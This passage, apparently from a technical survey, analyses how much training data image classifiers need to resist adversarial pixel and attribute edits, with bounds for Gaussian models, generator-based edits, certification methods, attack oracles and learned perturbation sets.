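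The part of the loss that comes from θ matters more here. It can be as large as 49,000 if one of the patterns lines up with θ, and the robust error is then up to about 4.4% after one example and 0.8% after two. By comparison, the sample mean needs 22 examples against pixel perturbations. If the patterns have random orientations, the loss from θ is negligible, and the robust error after one example is about 1.1%, almost the same as the error without an adversary.

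It would take about 1,000 attributes for the noise from a single training image to reduce the signal by a quarter. The bound may overstate the loss for some subspaces. If the adversary can change only a fixed set of k pixels, the noise reduces the signal by about 0.8εkσ/√n. This is about √(k/d) times the general bound, because changing k pixels by at most ε each gives a perturbation of length at most ε√k, not ε√d.

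### A known subspace that leaves enough of the signal

When the size of the edits is unlimited and a template responds even slightly to one of the patterns, the adversary can increase that attribute until the score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100%. A plain average of the training images almost always responds to some pattern because of its noise.

A learner who knows the patterns can avoid this by subtracting from each image the part that lies in the subspace and averaging what is left. The resulting template is orthogonal to every possible edit, so h(w) = 0 and the robust error equals the standard error. However, the learner loses the signal that was in the subspace.

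Let ρ be the share of ‖θ‖² outside the subspace. After n examples, the average score is about ρd. The template has length at most about √(ρd + σ²d/n), so the ratio of score to noise is at least about

ρd / ( σ√(ρd + σ²d/n) ).

Here the noise in the template is much larger than the signal, so this ratio is close to ρ√(dn)/σ². With ρ = 1/2, four times as many examples make up for the lost signal. Robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than standard learning, for any k and edits of any size.

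In the colour image, the error with ρ = 1/2 is 12% after one example and 1.0% after four. Three randomly oriented patterns would account for only about 3/196,608 of ‖θ‖², so removing them would make no noticeable difference.

A very large k does little harm if the learner knows the subspace. Suppose the adversary controls 98,304 directions, half of the total, and these contain half of ‖θ‖². Removing them also removes half of the noise, and two examples then bring the robust error down to 1.0%. A learner who keeps the plain average would need about 13 examples to guarantee the same error, and the guarantee holds only if the adversary also stays within the pixel limit of 1/4. Knowing which features the adversary can change therefore helps much more when k is large than when it is three.

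We can check the projection against the optimal robust classifier. Dan and colleagues' formula gives the best template as Σ⁻¹(θ − s), where s is the allowed edit closest to θ. For unlimited edits in a subspace, s is the part of θ inside that subspace, and Σ is σ²I. The best template is therefore a multiple of the part of θ outside the subspace, and the projected average approaches that part as n grows.

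This check has a small technical gap. Bhagoji and colleagues, who first proved the optimality result, assumed that multiples of K eventually reach every possible image, which isn't true of a subspace with k < d. A direct argument is enough here. The adversary can remove the inside part of θ from the positive cluster and its negative from the negative cluster. The remaining centres are 2√(ρd) apart, so no classifier has an error below Φ(−√(ρd)/σ). The template made from the outside part of θ attains exactly this error because no edit affects its score.

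Discarding the whole subspace can lose useful evidence when the edits are limited. An adversary who can only lighten hair slightly can't turn black hair blond, so hair colour may still be informative. The optimal formula keeps the part of θ in the subspace that the adversary can't cancel, which the projection discards.

### All of the signal inside a known subspace

If θ lies entirely in the subspace, the projection leaves only noise. The learner then has to rely on attributes that the adversary can edit, so it can succeed only if the edits are limited.

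The k attributes share a signal of length √d, so the typical signal in each is √(d/k). Suppose the adversary can change each attribute by up to a fraction ε of this amount. The limit applies to the attribute values, so individual pixels may change by more or less than ε.

To find how much data this requires, we rotate the coordinates so that the k patterns become the first k axes. The rotation doesn't change the problem here because the limits on the edits apply along the new axes. The other d − k coordinates contain noise unrelated to the label, so a learner who knows the patterns can ignore them. We then divide the first k coordinates by √(d/k). The pattern now has length √k, the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ√(k/d). This is the pixel problem with k in place of d.

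The pixel theorems cover noise of order k^(1/4) in the new units, or σ of order √d/k^(1/4) in the original ones. At this noise level, the results of Schmidt and colleagues imply that order ε²√k examples are enough and that no learner can succeed with fewer than order ε²√k/log k. The upper bound holds when the noise is below a small constant times k^(1/4), as in the pixel case, and ε is at most 1/4.

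These bounds are of little use for an editor with three attributes, because the square root of 3 is less than 2 and the theorem's guaranteed probability of success, 1 − 2exp(−k/(8(s² + 1))) with s for the rescaled noise, is negative for k = 3. A direct calculation is more informative. Because the colour image has 3 × 256² values, the typical signal in each of the three attributes is 256. With ε = 1/4, the adversary can change each attribute by up to 64, while the noise in each has a standard deviation of 13.8. After the strongest edit, the two cluster centres are still at least 24 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, so one training example is more than enough.

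The growth with √k appears only with many attributes and more noise. With k = 10,000 and σ = 29, the problem without an adversary is about as hard as in the earlier colour image example, with an error of about 1% after one example. For ε = 1/4, the exact formula of Bhagoji and colleagues gives an average robust error of 2.3% after four examples and 0.8% after five. The best learner needed ten examples when all 196,608 pixels could be perturbed. An editor with 10,000 separate attributes is hard to imagine, but the example shows that the number of examples needed rises slowly even when all the evidence can be edited.

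### A direction chosen after the training data

Even with only one attribute, robust learning needs as much data as it does against a pixel attack if the adversary chooses the attribute's pattern after seeing the training images.

When the editor's only pattern is m, the best estimate of θ from the training data, the number of examples needed is of order ε²√d, up to a log d factor, even though k = 1. The lower bound for pixel perturbations still holds because the adversary in its proof uses only the perturbation m, and the editor can carry out the same attack with two settings of one attribute, one for each class. The upper bound for pixel attacks also holds because the edits stay within the pixel limit.

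The exact figures for the colour image also apply to attribute edits. After one training example, about a hundred of the 196,608 entries of m are larger than ε = 1/4, so the adversary uses a copy of m with those entries reduced to 1/4. The optimal pairing of Bhagoji and colleagues moves the clusters towards each other by this one vector, so their lower bound holds even for an editor with a single attribute. The best learner again needs ten examples to get below 1% error.

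This seems to contradict the result for a known subspace. The learner has the same training data as the adversary, so it can work out the pattern too. After one example, about 99.5% of ‖θ‖² lies outside that pattern, so by the earlier argument the learner should be able to project out this one direction and lose almost nothing.

Here m is a multiple of the learner's own average, so projecting it out removes almost all of the learner's information about θ. Most of the signal is still in the images, but the learner has almost no evidence left about its direction. When the subspace is fixed in advance, the noise in the training average is independent of it, so plenty of evidence remains outside the subspace.

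If one new photograph arrives after the adversary has committed to its pattern, the learner can remove that pattern from the photograph and use the rest as its template. This gives an error of about 1%, even if edits along the pattern have no size limit. One example that the adversary hasn't seen is therefore about as useful to the learner as ten that it has seen.

This may matter for real editors. An image generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier could learn some of that collection's accidental features, and its attributes would then not be independent of the classifier's training noise. We can't infer the size of this effect in practice from the Gaussian model, but the model gives a reason to train the generator and the classifier on separate photographs. An experiment that uses the same collection for both could overestimate how much data robustness needs.

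An adversary who chooses its pattern after seeing the finished template can match the template's sign in each pixel and use the same magnitude everywhere. A single attribute with this pattern does as much damage as the strongest pixel attack.

### Edits that can erase the pattern

If K contains θ, the adversary can move both cluster centres to zero. No classifier then has a robust error below one half, even if its designer knows θ exactly, so more training examples don't help. In Dan and colleagues' formula, the closest allowed edit is s = θ, so the best template is zero.

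One attribute is also enough for this if its pattern lines up with θ and its range of settings is wide enough. Under a pixel limit, that means ε must be at least the largest entry of θ.

The rescaling edits in Joshi and colleagues' synthetic experiments can have the same effect, because they also discard everything outside the k patterns. If the adversary is allowed to set all the scaling factors to zero, every image becomes the same blank image. The 2019 theorem doesn't cover these edits.

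An edit that removes all the evidence for one class may also change the correct answer, and then the robust error no longer measures what it should. But the learner can need very large amounts of data well before the edits go that far. With unlimited edits in a known subspace, the number of examples needed grows roughly like 1/ρ² as ρ, the share of ‖θ‖² outside the subspace, shrinks. In the colour image, reaching a robust error of 1% requires about four examples when ρ is 50%, about 105 when it is 10% and about 21,000 when it is 1%. When ρ is below roughly 0.5%, even a learner who knows θ can't reach a robust error of 1%.

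## Attribute edits made by a known generator

Real face editors aren't linear and faces don't form Gaussian clusters, so the calculations for the two-cluster model don't apply to them. The distribution-free theorems of 2026 still apply, because they don't require linear edits or a known distribution.

### The theorems with a generator in place

Suppose the learner has a copy of the generator G, and the adversary may choose any attribute vector a from a fixed set A. The perturbation map is then

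U(x) = {G(x, a) : a in A}.

Apart from a technical measurability condition, Hanneke and Shaeiri and Montasser require only that the learner knows the map U and that no U(x) is empty. So if some member of H labels every permitted edit of every face correctly, order (v + log(1/δ))/α examples are enough for a robust error of α. This holds for any generator G, whatever its architecture, even one whose output jumps when an attribute changes slightly. The number of attributes k doesn't appear in the bound. Letting the adversary pick among several generators, or apply them one after another, changes the map but not the bound.

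Face generators redraw the whole picture, so G(x, a) can differ from x even when the attributes a describe the face correctly. U(x) then leaves out the original photograph, and a classifier with low robust error could still fail on unedited faces. Adding x to U(x) fixes this without changing the bound.

A generator can also make the problem easier than the bound suggests. In the counting proof of Hanneke and Shaeiri, v matters only because it limits the number of ways H can label the witnesses, which are the altered images that fool the vote. If the adversary has to use outputs of G, every witness is one of those outputs, so we can replace v by the VC dimension of H on the images that G can produce. Take halfspaces on a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, where v is 196,609. If G uses a linear decoder on a code of 512 numbers, its images span at most 512 dimensions and the VC dimension is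 at most 513. Real decoders are nonlinear, which can undo most of this reduction. For a decoder whose pixels are quadratic functions of the code, the same argument only gives a bound of 131,841.

### Networks with more capacity than data

For deep networks, the bound is usually too large to be useful. Their VC dimension v can exceed the number of weights. If v is 10 million and the target error is 1%, the formula requires a billion examples, ignoring constants, while CelebA has about 200,000 photographs. With 200,000 examples, v/n is 50, which is uninformative as a bound because a probability is never more than 1.

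The same formula is just as uninformative without an adversary, yet ordinary training on CelebA produces networks that are right on more than 99% of new faces. The theorems therefore compare only worst cases. They show that no generator can increase the worst-case data requirement for a class by more than a constant factor, but they don't give the number of photographs a network needs to resist edits of age or glasses.

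The agnostic guarantee is also relative to R, the robust error of the best classifier in H, and R may be high. A larger architecture might have a lower R, but it would also have a larger v.

### One run of RERM on a grid of attributes

Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to a single run of RERM, not to a vote. The earlier bound for a single run, v log|U|/α up to other logarithms, applies only if the number |U| of options per image is finite. We can ensure this by restricting each attribute to a few levels.

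| Adversary | Options per image | log\|U\| |
|---|---|---|
| 3 attributes, 11 levels each | 1,331 | 7.2 |
| 10 attributes, 11 levels each | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 24 |
| 10 attributes, 101 levels each | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 46 |
| Each colour value of a 256 by 256 image, 17 levels | 17 to the power 196,608 | 557,000 |

The last row has 17 levels because each colour value can move by up to eight grey levels either way, the usual radius on CIFAR-10. The bound for these pixel changes is about 23,000 times the bound for ten attributes at 11 levels.

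Both figures are upper bounds, and the pixel one can be extremely loose, so they do not show that pixel robustness takes 23,000 times as many photographs. For halfspaces, Cullina and colleagues showed that the adversarial VC dimension equals v under pixel perturbations, so a single RERM does not need the factor of 557,000. A vote removes the factor for every class.

For some classes, a proper learner, such as a single run of RERM, can't avoid the factor log|U|. With ten attributes on this grid, a single run needs at most about 24 times as much data as the vote, even for the worst class, ignoring constants and the other logarithms. So one proven benefit of a small k, when each attribute has few levels, is that it limits how much more data a single robustly trained classifier can need than a vote. With pixel changes, the gap can be much larger.

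### Between the grid points

Real attributes vary continuously, so a classifier that is right at all 11 ages on a grid may be wrong at an age between two of them. To cover the whole range, theorists study the composed class, which contains the function (x, a) ↦ f(G(x, a)) for each classifier f, and ask how quickly each function's output can change with a.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, did this for any edit function, not just added noise. They assume the loss changes by at most L when the edit parameters change by one unit. To compare classifiers to within a tolerance t, they lay a grid over A so fine that every permitted a lies within t/(2L) of a grid point. They then make one edited copy of each training image for each grid point. If two classifiers have nearly the same ordinary loss on all these copies, they also have nearly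 the same worst-case loss on each training image, because moving from any permitted edit to the nearest grid point changes either loss by at most t/2. The number of essentially different classifiers, called the covering number, is thus no larger for the adversarial problem than for an ordinary problem on the enlarged training set.

With three attributes between −1 and 1, L = 10 and t = 0.1, the grid has 200 levels per attribute and 8 million points. But for many classes, including the usual norm-limited networks, only the logarithm of this number enters the bound, and here it is 16. The logarithm grows in proportion to the number of attributes, k, and the bound on the gap between training and test loss contains its square root, so the number of examples in the bound grows roughly like k. A generator whose output changes 1,000 times as fast raises the logarithm only from 16 to 37.

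In the worked example, an adversary rotates and shears an image using a matrix with four entries. The resulting bounds for linear classifiers and deep networks depend on the number of pixels d only through logarithms, apart from any effect d has on the length of the images. The bound for pixel perturbations has a factor of √d in two places. One comes from limiting images by their length but perturbations by the largest change to a pixel, and the other comes from the size of the grid.

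Again, part of the difference comes from the method. For linear classifiers under pixel attack, the 2019 bound of Yin and colleagues has one fewer factor of √d because they could write down the worst perturbation exactly and needed no grid. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) argues that covers like those of Mustafa and colleagues are less precise than those for standard learning. To close this gap, it defines a covering number that holds uniformly across perturbation sets.

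For deep networks, these bounds replace v with a product of limits on the layers' weights, divided by the margin by which the network must be right. Ten layers that can each double the length of a signal multiply the error bound by 1,024 and the number of examples it requires by about a million, which makes the factor for three attributes minor by comparison.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, replaced the limit on L with a different condition: a classifier that fails at one edit must fail throughout some small ball of permitted edits containing that edit. They also allowed some tolerance. For example, the learner might run RERM on attribute values between −1 and 1 while the adversary is limited to values between −0.9 and 0.9. If every failure covers a ball of radius 0.05, then 20 levels per attribute are enough to detect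 it, and order v·k·log 20/α² examples are enough for a single run of RERM. With ten attributes, k log 20 is 30. They proved that the condition holds for halfspaces under norm-bounded perturbations, but someone would have to check whether it holds for a generator.

### Finding the worst edit

All these results assume that RERM finds the worst edit of each training image. Because f and G are both deep networks, the loss of f(G(x, a)) can have many separate peaks as a varies, and a gradient search may stop at a low one. This is a practical concern, since the AttGAN search of Joshi and colleagues failed even with five attributes.

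When k is small, a computer can try every point on a coarse grid. If it can edit and classify 1,000 images per second, searching three attributes at 11 levels each takes 1.3 seconds per photograph, or three days for one pass through CelebA. Searching ten attributes at 11 levels each takes 300 days for one photograph. The search time is proportional to the number of grid points, while the statistical bounds depend only on the logarithm of that number.

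The 2026 theorems assume an exact RERM, so they give no guarantee if the search misses a harmful edit. A certificate can rule this out by proving that a particular classifier gives the right answer on every edit of a particular image within a stated range. In the realizable case, a member of H with a certificate for each training image has no robust errors on those images, so it is a valid output of RERM regardless of how it was trained. Montasser notes that an efficient method for exact RERM would also make robust learning efficient in the realizable case, as long as the number of runs in the vote is manageable.

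### Certificates for brightness, blur and rotation

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies robustness to transformations that have a few parameters. It smooths over those parameters by taking a vote of the classifier's predictions on many randomly transformed copies of the image.

Brightness is the simplest case. The adversary adds an amount b to every pixel, and a further random amount is added before each vote, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The sum is Gaussian with mean b and the same standard deviation, so the adversary can only shift the distribution. If the right class gets 90% of the vote on the original image, it still gets at least Φ(1.28 − |b|/s) after the shift, where Φ is the normal distribution function as before. It therefore keeps its majority whenever |b| < 1.28s. This guarantee requires no grid, and it doesn't depend on how many pixels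 change or how far the edited image is from the original.

The argument works because two brightness changes in a row equal one brightness change. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. Gaussian blur is also resolvable, and they found that drawing the random amount of blur from an exponential distribution gives better certificates than drawing it from a Gaussian distribution.

Rotation isn't resolvable, because rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 doesn't give exactly the same picture as rotating it by 30. A rotated pixel usually lands between the squares of the image grid, so the computer has to interpolate. To certify against rotation, Li and colleagues rotate the image by many closely spaced angles and compute an upper limit on how far a picture at any angle in between can be from the nearest sampled one. They then certify each sampled picture against all pixel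 changes up to that size. On ImageNet, this certified the right answer for 30.4% of test images at every angle up to 30 degrees either way. The remaining images aren't necessarily vulnerable, because certification can also fail when the distance estimate is too cautious.

In tests, random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced one strong ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. An adversary who controls only one parameter can evidently do great damage even by choosing its value at random.

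### Certificates for generated edits

An image generator generally isn't resolvable either. As an attribute changes, the generated image traces a curve through the space of all images. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, point out that the set of images produced this way is far from convex. Many verification methods enclose the possible inputs in a convex region, which here would include many images that the generator never produces. The paper's method, ApproxLine, instead follows the line between two codes in the generator's internal space.

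*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) extended this to weather, artistic style and facial changes such as closing the eyes. Yuan and colleagues adjust the generator's internal space so that different attributes correspond to perpendicular directions and small movements produce small changes in the picture. All edits of one attribute then form a line segment. If the generator and the classifier are built from piecewise linear units, the output along that segment is also piecewise linear, and a computer can find every bend and check the label between bends. The certification is then sound, meaning it never approves a classifier that some edit fools, and complete, meaning it approves every robust classifier. Yuan and colleagues report that the computation required falls from exponential to polynomial.

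However, each segment covers only one attribute. Separate certificates for glasses, age and smiling don't rule out a harmful combination of the three, and RERM against an adversary who controls all three must account for such combinations.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, object that generator-based methods need a lot of training data for each kind of variation. In the bounds above, n doesn't include that data. They work with models that turn pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings, and label a picture with the sentence whose embedding is closest. Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. Rotating the picture's embedding within that plane makes it more or less triangular by the model's measure, and a formula gives the exact angle at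 which the label changes. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the range and then becomes "samosa".

This setting also allows robust learning in which every step is tractable. If the image encoder is fixed and H contains the halfspaces on an embedding of 512 numbers, then v is 513, and the formula gives about 51,000 examples for a robust error of 1%, ignoring the constant. The score of a rotated embedding is a constant plus a sine wave in the angle, so the worst edit has a formula. In the realizable case, RERM becomes a convex problem, because each edit of each example imposes one linear constraint on the halfspace. The weakness is that a rotated embedding may not belong to any real photograph, and a photograph of an actual triangular gyoza may have a different embedding.

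### Ignoring a small share of the edits

Tolerating a few failures also avoids the search for the worst edit. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) fix a probability distribution over the edits and count an image as an error only if more than a fraction β of its edits fool the classifier. They train by drawing random edits of each image and reducing the average loss on the fraction β with the highest loss. Finding the loss threshold for that fraction is a convex problem in one variable, whatever the classifier.

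Allowing the learner to ignore a small share of perturbations can provably reduce the amount of data it needs. For any β₀ below one half, there is a class for which robustness to all perturbations takes order log(1/β₀) examples, while a constant number is enough if the learner may ignore a share β₀ of the perturbations. With β₀ = 0.001, the logarithm to base 2 is about 10. The class depends on β₀, so the result doesn't show that the relaxation helps in general.

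Raman and colleagues showed that this relaxation doesn't help in general. For every β, they built a class with v at most 1 that no proper learner can learn in this relaxed sense. Around certain images, every classifier in the class already fails on a share β of the perturbations, so a tiny extra region, different for each classifier, decides whether the image counts as an error. These regions play the same role as the private points in the worst-case construction.

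A gap between two thresholds removes the difficulty. Let the learner run ordinary RERM, which tries to get every edit right, and then judge the result by whether more than a share β of edits fail. Raman and colleagues proved that its error exceeds the best worst-case robust error R by at most α once n is of order

(v·log(1/(βα))/β² + log(1/δ))/α².

The bound on sample size does not contain k, d or |U|, and the edits can be continuous without any limit on how fast the generator's output changes. This works because the share of failing edits is an average over edits. For any single edit, the gap between training and test error shrinks at the standard rate for a class of VC dimension v, and averaging over edits can't make this rate worse. Moving from an average to a threshold introduces the factor 1/β².

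For a few attributes, that factor makes the relaxed bound larger unless β is large. At β = 1% the factor is 10,000, compared with 24 for the grid of ten attributes at 11 levels with no failures allowed. Ignoring the other logarithms, the relaxed bound is smaller than the bound for that grid only if β is above 20%. It is smaller than the bound for the pixel grid even at β = 0.14%.

The experiments of Robey and colleagues show how much robustness to pixel attacks the relaxation gives up. On CIFAR-10, their network classified at least 99% of random perturbations correctly for 88.6% of test images, compared with 82.3% for a standard adversarially trained network. Under a gradient attack, which searches for the 1% of perturbations that their training ignored, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained network.

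The two notions of robustness are much closer when there are few attributes. Robey and colleagues found that, for Gaussian clusters, ignoring a fixed share of a ball of perturbations has the same effect on the best linear classifier as shrinking the ball. In 196,608 dimensions, ignoring the most harmful 1% is equivalent to shrinking the radius about 190-fold, because nearly all perturbations in the ball are almost perpendicular to the direction that does damage. If attribute edits are also spread evenly over a ball and the classifier is linear, ignoring the same 1% reduces the radius by 37% for ten attributes and by only 12% for three.

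## Edits the learner knows only through examples or attacks

The bounds for a known generator assume that the learner can list the permitted edits of every training image. For a pixel adversary, the number ε is enough to specify them. But no formula defines "the same face, older", and the team training a classifier rarely has a copy of the tool an attacker will use. The team then needs information about the edits that labelled photographs don't provide.

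A problem on the number line shows why. Half of the inputs are at −3 with the label +1, and the other half are at 3 with the label −1. H contains every classifier that outputs +1 up to some threshold and −1 beyond it. The adversary can move the left inputs right by up to a and the right inputs left by up to b, where a + b is just under 6. This leaves a tiny gap between the two groups, and only a threshold in that gap is robust. Any other threshold has a robust error of at least 50%. Two labelled examples, one from each side, reveal the whole distribution, but more examples would not help the learner find the gap.

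### Querying a perfect attacker

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that learns about the permitted edits by querying an attacker. The attacker, called a perfect attack oracle, takes any classifier and any labelled image, and either returns a permitted edit that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

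Suppose the gap on the number line can be in only 256 places. The learner tries the middle threshold, and a successful attack shows which side the gap is on. By repeating this on the remaining places, the learner finds the gap after at most eight successful attacks. If the gap can be anywhere on a continuous line, an attacker that always returns the least informative edit can keep the search going forever.

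The Littlestone dimension, written λ here, measures this difficulty for any class. It is defined by a game in which a learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then sees the right answer. An opponent chooses the inputs and the answers, but some member of H must agree with all the answers. λ is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on every learner. It is never smaller than v and can be much larger. For 256 thresholds, v is 1 and λ is 8. For all thresholds on a continuous line, v is still 1 but λ is infinite.

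CycleRobust, the simplest method of Montasser and colleagues, starts with a learner that makes at most λ mistakes in this game. It shows the attacker the current classifier and each training image in turn. When an attack succeeds, the learner receives the edited image with its correct label and updates the classifier. Each successful attack is a mistake in the game, so there are at most λ of them, and within λ + 1 passes the classifier withstands the attacker on every training image. In the realizable case, order (λ + log(1/δ))/α images are enough, with about λ queries per image.

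For halfspaces on the 100 by 100 greyscale photograph, v is 10,001. λ is finite because pixel values are whole numbers, but counting the possible classifiers only shows that λ is at most about 800 million. With that value, the bound for CycleRobust at a target error of 1% is 80 billion photographs.

A second method from the same paper uses a vote. It needs order v·v*²/α images up to logarithms, where v* is the dual VC dimension, and this number doesn't depend on λ. But the number of queries is λ times an exponential function of v²v*². Even for v = v* = 3, that exponential is about 2⁸¹, ignoring constants and logarithms. In August 2026, Montasser used bagging to reduce the number of queries to λ times a polynomial in v and v*.

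The factor λ can't always be removed. For threshold classes, the number of queries must grow in proportion to λ even if the learner knows the data distribution exactly, so extra photographs can't compensate for too few queries. A class is therefore learnable against every perturbation map in this model only if λ is finite.

Working with attackers makes it easy to add new edits. If a team has one perfect attacker for glasses and another for age, calling both gives a perfect attacker for an adversary who may make either edit. As with separate certificates, this doesn't cover an adversary who changes glasses and age together.

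### Attackers that miss some edits

Real attacks are searches that can fail, so Montasser and colleagues also considered an imperfect attacker and required only a low error against that attacker's future attacks. The learner attacks each new training image once and updates the classifier whenever an attack succeeds. It stops when one classifier has withstood enough attacks in a row.

Suppose λ = 100, the target error α is 1% and the permitted failure probability δ is 5%. A run of 761 attacks on fresh images is then long enough. A classifier with an error above 1% survives such a run with probability at most 0.99⁷⁶¹, about 0.05%. At most 101 different classifiers appear during training, so the chance that any of them does so is below 5%. Training therefore takes at most about 77,000 images and the same number of attacks. In general, on the order of λ log(λ/δ)/α images and attacks are enough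 in the realizable case.

The guarantee doesn't cover a better attacker. For example, a classifier trained to withstand the optimized AttGAN attack of Joshi and colleagues might still fail against ten random settings, which did more damage than the optimized attack when the adversary had five attributes. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a bound in terms of v is possible here, and what happens when the attacker changes after training.

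If the team can keep updating the classifier after release, it doesn't need to know the attacker in advance. If it learns the true label after each successful attack, then in the realizable case it can limit the total number of successful attacks to λ, even if the attacker adapts or a new one takes over. But the team has to notice the attacks, which may be hard when an edited face looks like any other photograph.

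### One edit set out of a known family

Often the team knows what kind of edits to expect but not their extent. It might expect an adversary to age faces but not know whether the limit is 10 or 30 years. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner assume that the true perturbation map belongs to a known family.

The easiest families are nested, so that each map permits everything the smaller ones do, as with age ranges of 10, 20 and 30 years. In the realizable case, the learner can choose the largest map for which some member of H makes no robust errors on the training set. The true map passes this test, so the chosen map is at least as large, and the classifier correctly labels every edit of the training images that the true map permits. On the number line, if the adversary can move only the left inputs, the learner puts the threshold right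 next to 3 and is safe for every a below 6.

Lechner and colleagues proved a bound of order v·2^v·log(1/δ)/α for nested families. The 2026 theorems remove the exponential factor. A classifier that makes no errors under the larger map also makes none under the true one, so this procedure is a valid RERM for the true map. The counting proof of Hanneke and Shaeiri requires only a valid RERM, so voting over such classifiers takes order (v + log(1/δ))/α examples. Not knowing the extent of a nested edit increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

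This fails if the possible maps aren't nested. Suppose the adversary can move either the left inputs by up to 5 or the right inputs by up to 5, and the learner doesn't know which. The first case requires a threshold of at least 2, and the second requires one below −2. Both are realizable, and the learner can't distinguish them from unaltered data. With a perfect attacker it can, by preparing one classifier for each nested part of the family and using queries to choose among them. But an attacker isn't always enough. If the left inputs can move by up to a and the right inputs by up to b, where a and b can take any values that add up to just under 6, the search for the gap never ends.

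Unaltered data are also not enough for nested families in the agnostic case, even when v = 1. The best classifier for a narrow age range may differ from the best one for a wide range, and if neither is perfect, the learner can't choose between them by checking which has zero robust errors. Access to a perfect attacker solves this problem too.

Lechner and colleagues also let the classifier abstain, which counts as an error on an unaltered input but not on an altered one. On the number line, a learner that answers only at −3 and below or at 3 and above is never wrong, whatever a and b are. More generally, the learner can abstain unless all classifiers in H that fit the training data give the same label. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how quickly the region of disagreement grows as classifiers move away from the best one. If θ is finite, order θ²(v + log(1/δ))/α² examples are enough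 in the realizable case for every perturbation map at once.

This guarantee requires no pairs or queries, but it may have little practical use. For example, a face recognition system could meet it by refusing everyone who wears glasses now but didn't in their training photograph.

In *Robust Online Learning*, Ashkezari (2026) studied a finite family of candidate maps in a game with no data distribution. In each round, the learner sees an altered input, predicts its label and then sees the original input and the correct label. Comparing the original with the altered input can rule out some of the candidate maps. The bounds on mistakes grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which doubles when that number goes from a thousand to a million.

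### Learning the edit set from pairs

Pairs of original and altered images can also train a generator. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, used a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. The encoder takes both images and compresses the difference between them into a short code. The decoder reconstructs the altered image from the original and the code. The third network takes only the original and predicts which codes are likely. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes codes to which the third network assigns low probability.

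After training, the learner no longer needs altered images. The learned set for a new image x contains every image the decoder produces from x and a code within a chosen radius of the predicted centre. An attacker can search this ball of codes as it would search a set of attribute values.

Wong and Kolter proposed two criteria for a good learned set. The first, the necessary subset property, requires that for each real altered image, some code in the ball produces a close approximation. This matters for adversarial training, which can protect only against edits in the set. The second, sufficient likelihood, requires that real alterations have a high enough probability when codes are drawn at random. This matters for data augmentation, in which the learner trains on random edits.

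Wong and Kolter proved that a low training loss on a pair implies both properties for that pair. Their theorems don't show how many pairs are enough for the properties to hold on new images. They tested whether the properties hold on held-out data.

In the main experiment, the alterations were 12 kinds of severe blur, weather and digital corruption of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy on test images with these corruptions, with three other kinds that didn't appear in training, and under an attack that searches the learned set.

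| Training method | Corruptions seen in training | New corruptions | Attack within the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images from the pairs | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random edits from the learned set | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |
| Pixel-robust network of Carmon and colleagues | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |

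The two methods that trained on the learned set have an advantage in the last column, because the attack uses the same set. The column for new corruptions is a fairer test. There, training with the generator gave accuracy about five points higher than ordinary augmentation, which uses the corrupted images directly, so the generator made better use of the pairs.

A second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 kinds of lighting, to train networks that identify materials. Under the strongest lighting attack, networks trained adversarially on the learned set were 35.4% accurate, compared with 27.1% for networks trained on the real photographs. Under the real lighting conditions, the networks trained on the photographs were more accurate, at 45.2% compared with 41.7%.

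The number of pairs can also be misleading, as in the lighting data. The 25 photographs of each scene form 600 ordered pairs, but they all show the same objects. The generator's performance in a new room may therefore depend more on the number of scenes, which is a thousand, than on the 600,000 pairs.

### Learned sets that are too small or too large

If the learned set leaves out some real edits, the true robust error can be far higher than the measured one. Suppose each face has 1,000 equally common edits and the generator reproduces all but one. The generator fails on only 0.1% of random pairs of a face and one of its edits. But an adversary can use the missing edit on every face, and the robust error could reach 100% because training never covered that edit.

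If the learned set is too large, its robust error is an upper bound on the true robust error, so any guarantee for the learned set still holds for the real edits. By the 2026 theorems, the extra edits increase the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor. But they can raise R, the robust error of the best classifier in H, because the learner must give up evidence that the real adversary can't erase. The necessary subset property doesn't rule this out, because a set that contains every possible image satisfies it perfectly.

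The radius is the main way to trade one problem against the other, and we can calculate how many pairs are needed to set it. Suppose we keep the trained generator fixed, take 299 new pairs from different scenes, and choose the smallest radius that covers them all. With 95% confidence, that radius covers at least 99% of alterations drawn in the same way, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This holds for any generator and any number of attributes k, but it covers typical alterations, not the worst one, so it doesn't rule out the missing edit in the example above.

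### Transformations that preserve the label

Some edits have a structure that lets the learner use fewer examples. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) consider transformations, such as rotations, that form a group, meaning that each can be undone and applying two in a row is the same as applying one transformation in the group. The images reachable from an image x then form its orbit, and any two orbits are either identical or have no images in common. The test images are unaltered, and they study how many fewer examples the learner needs if it knows that labels don't change within an orbit.

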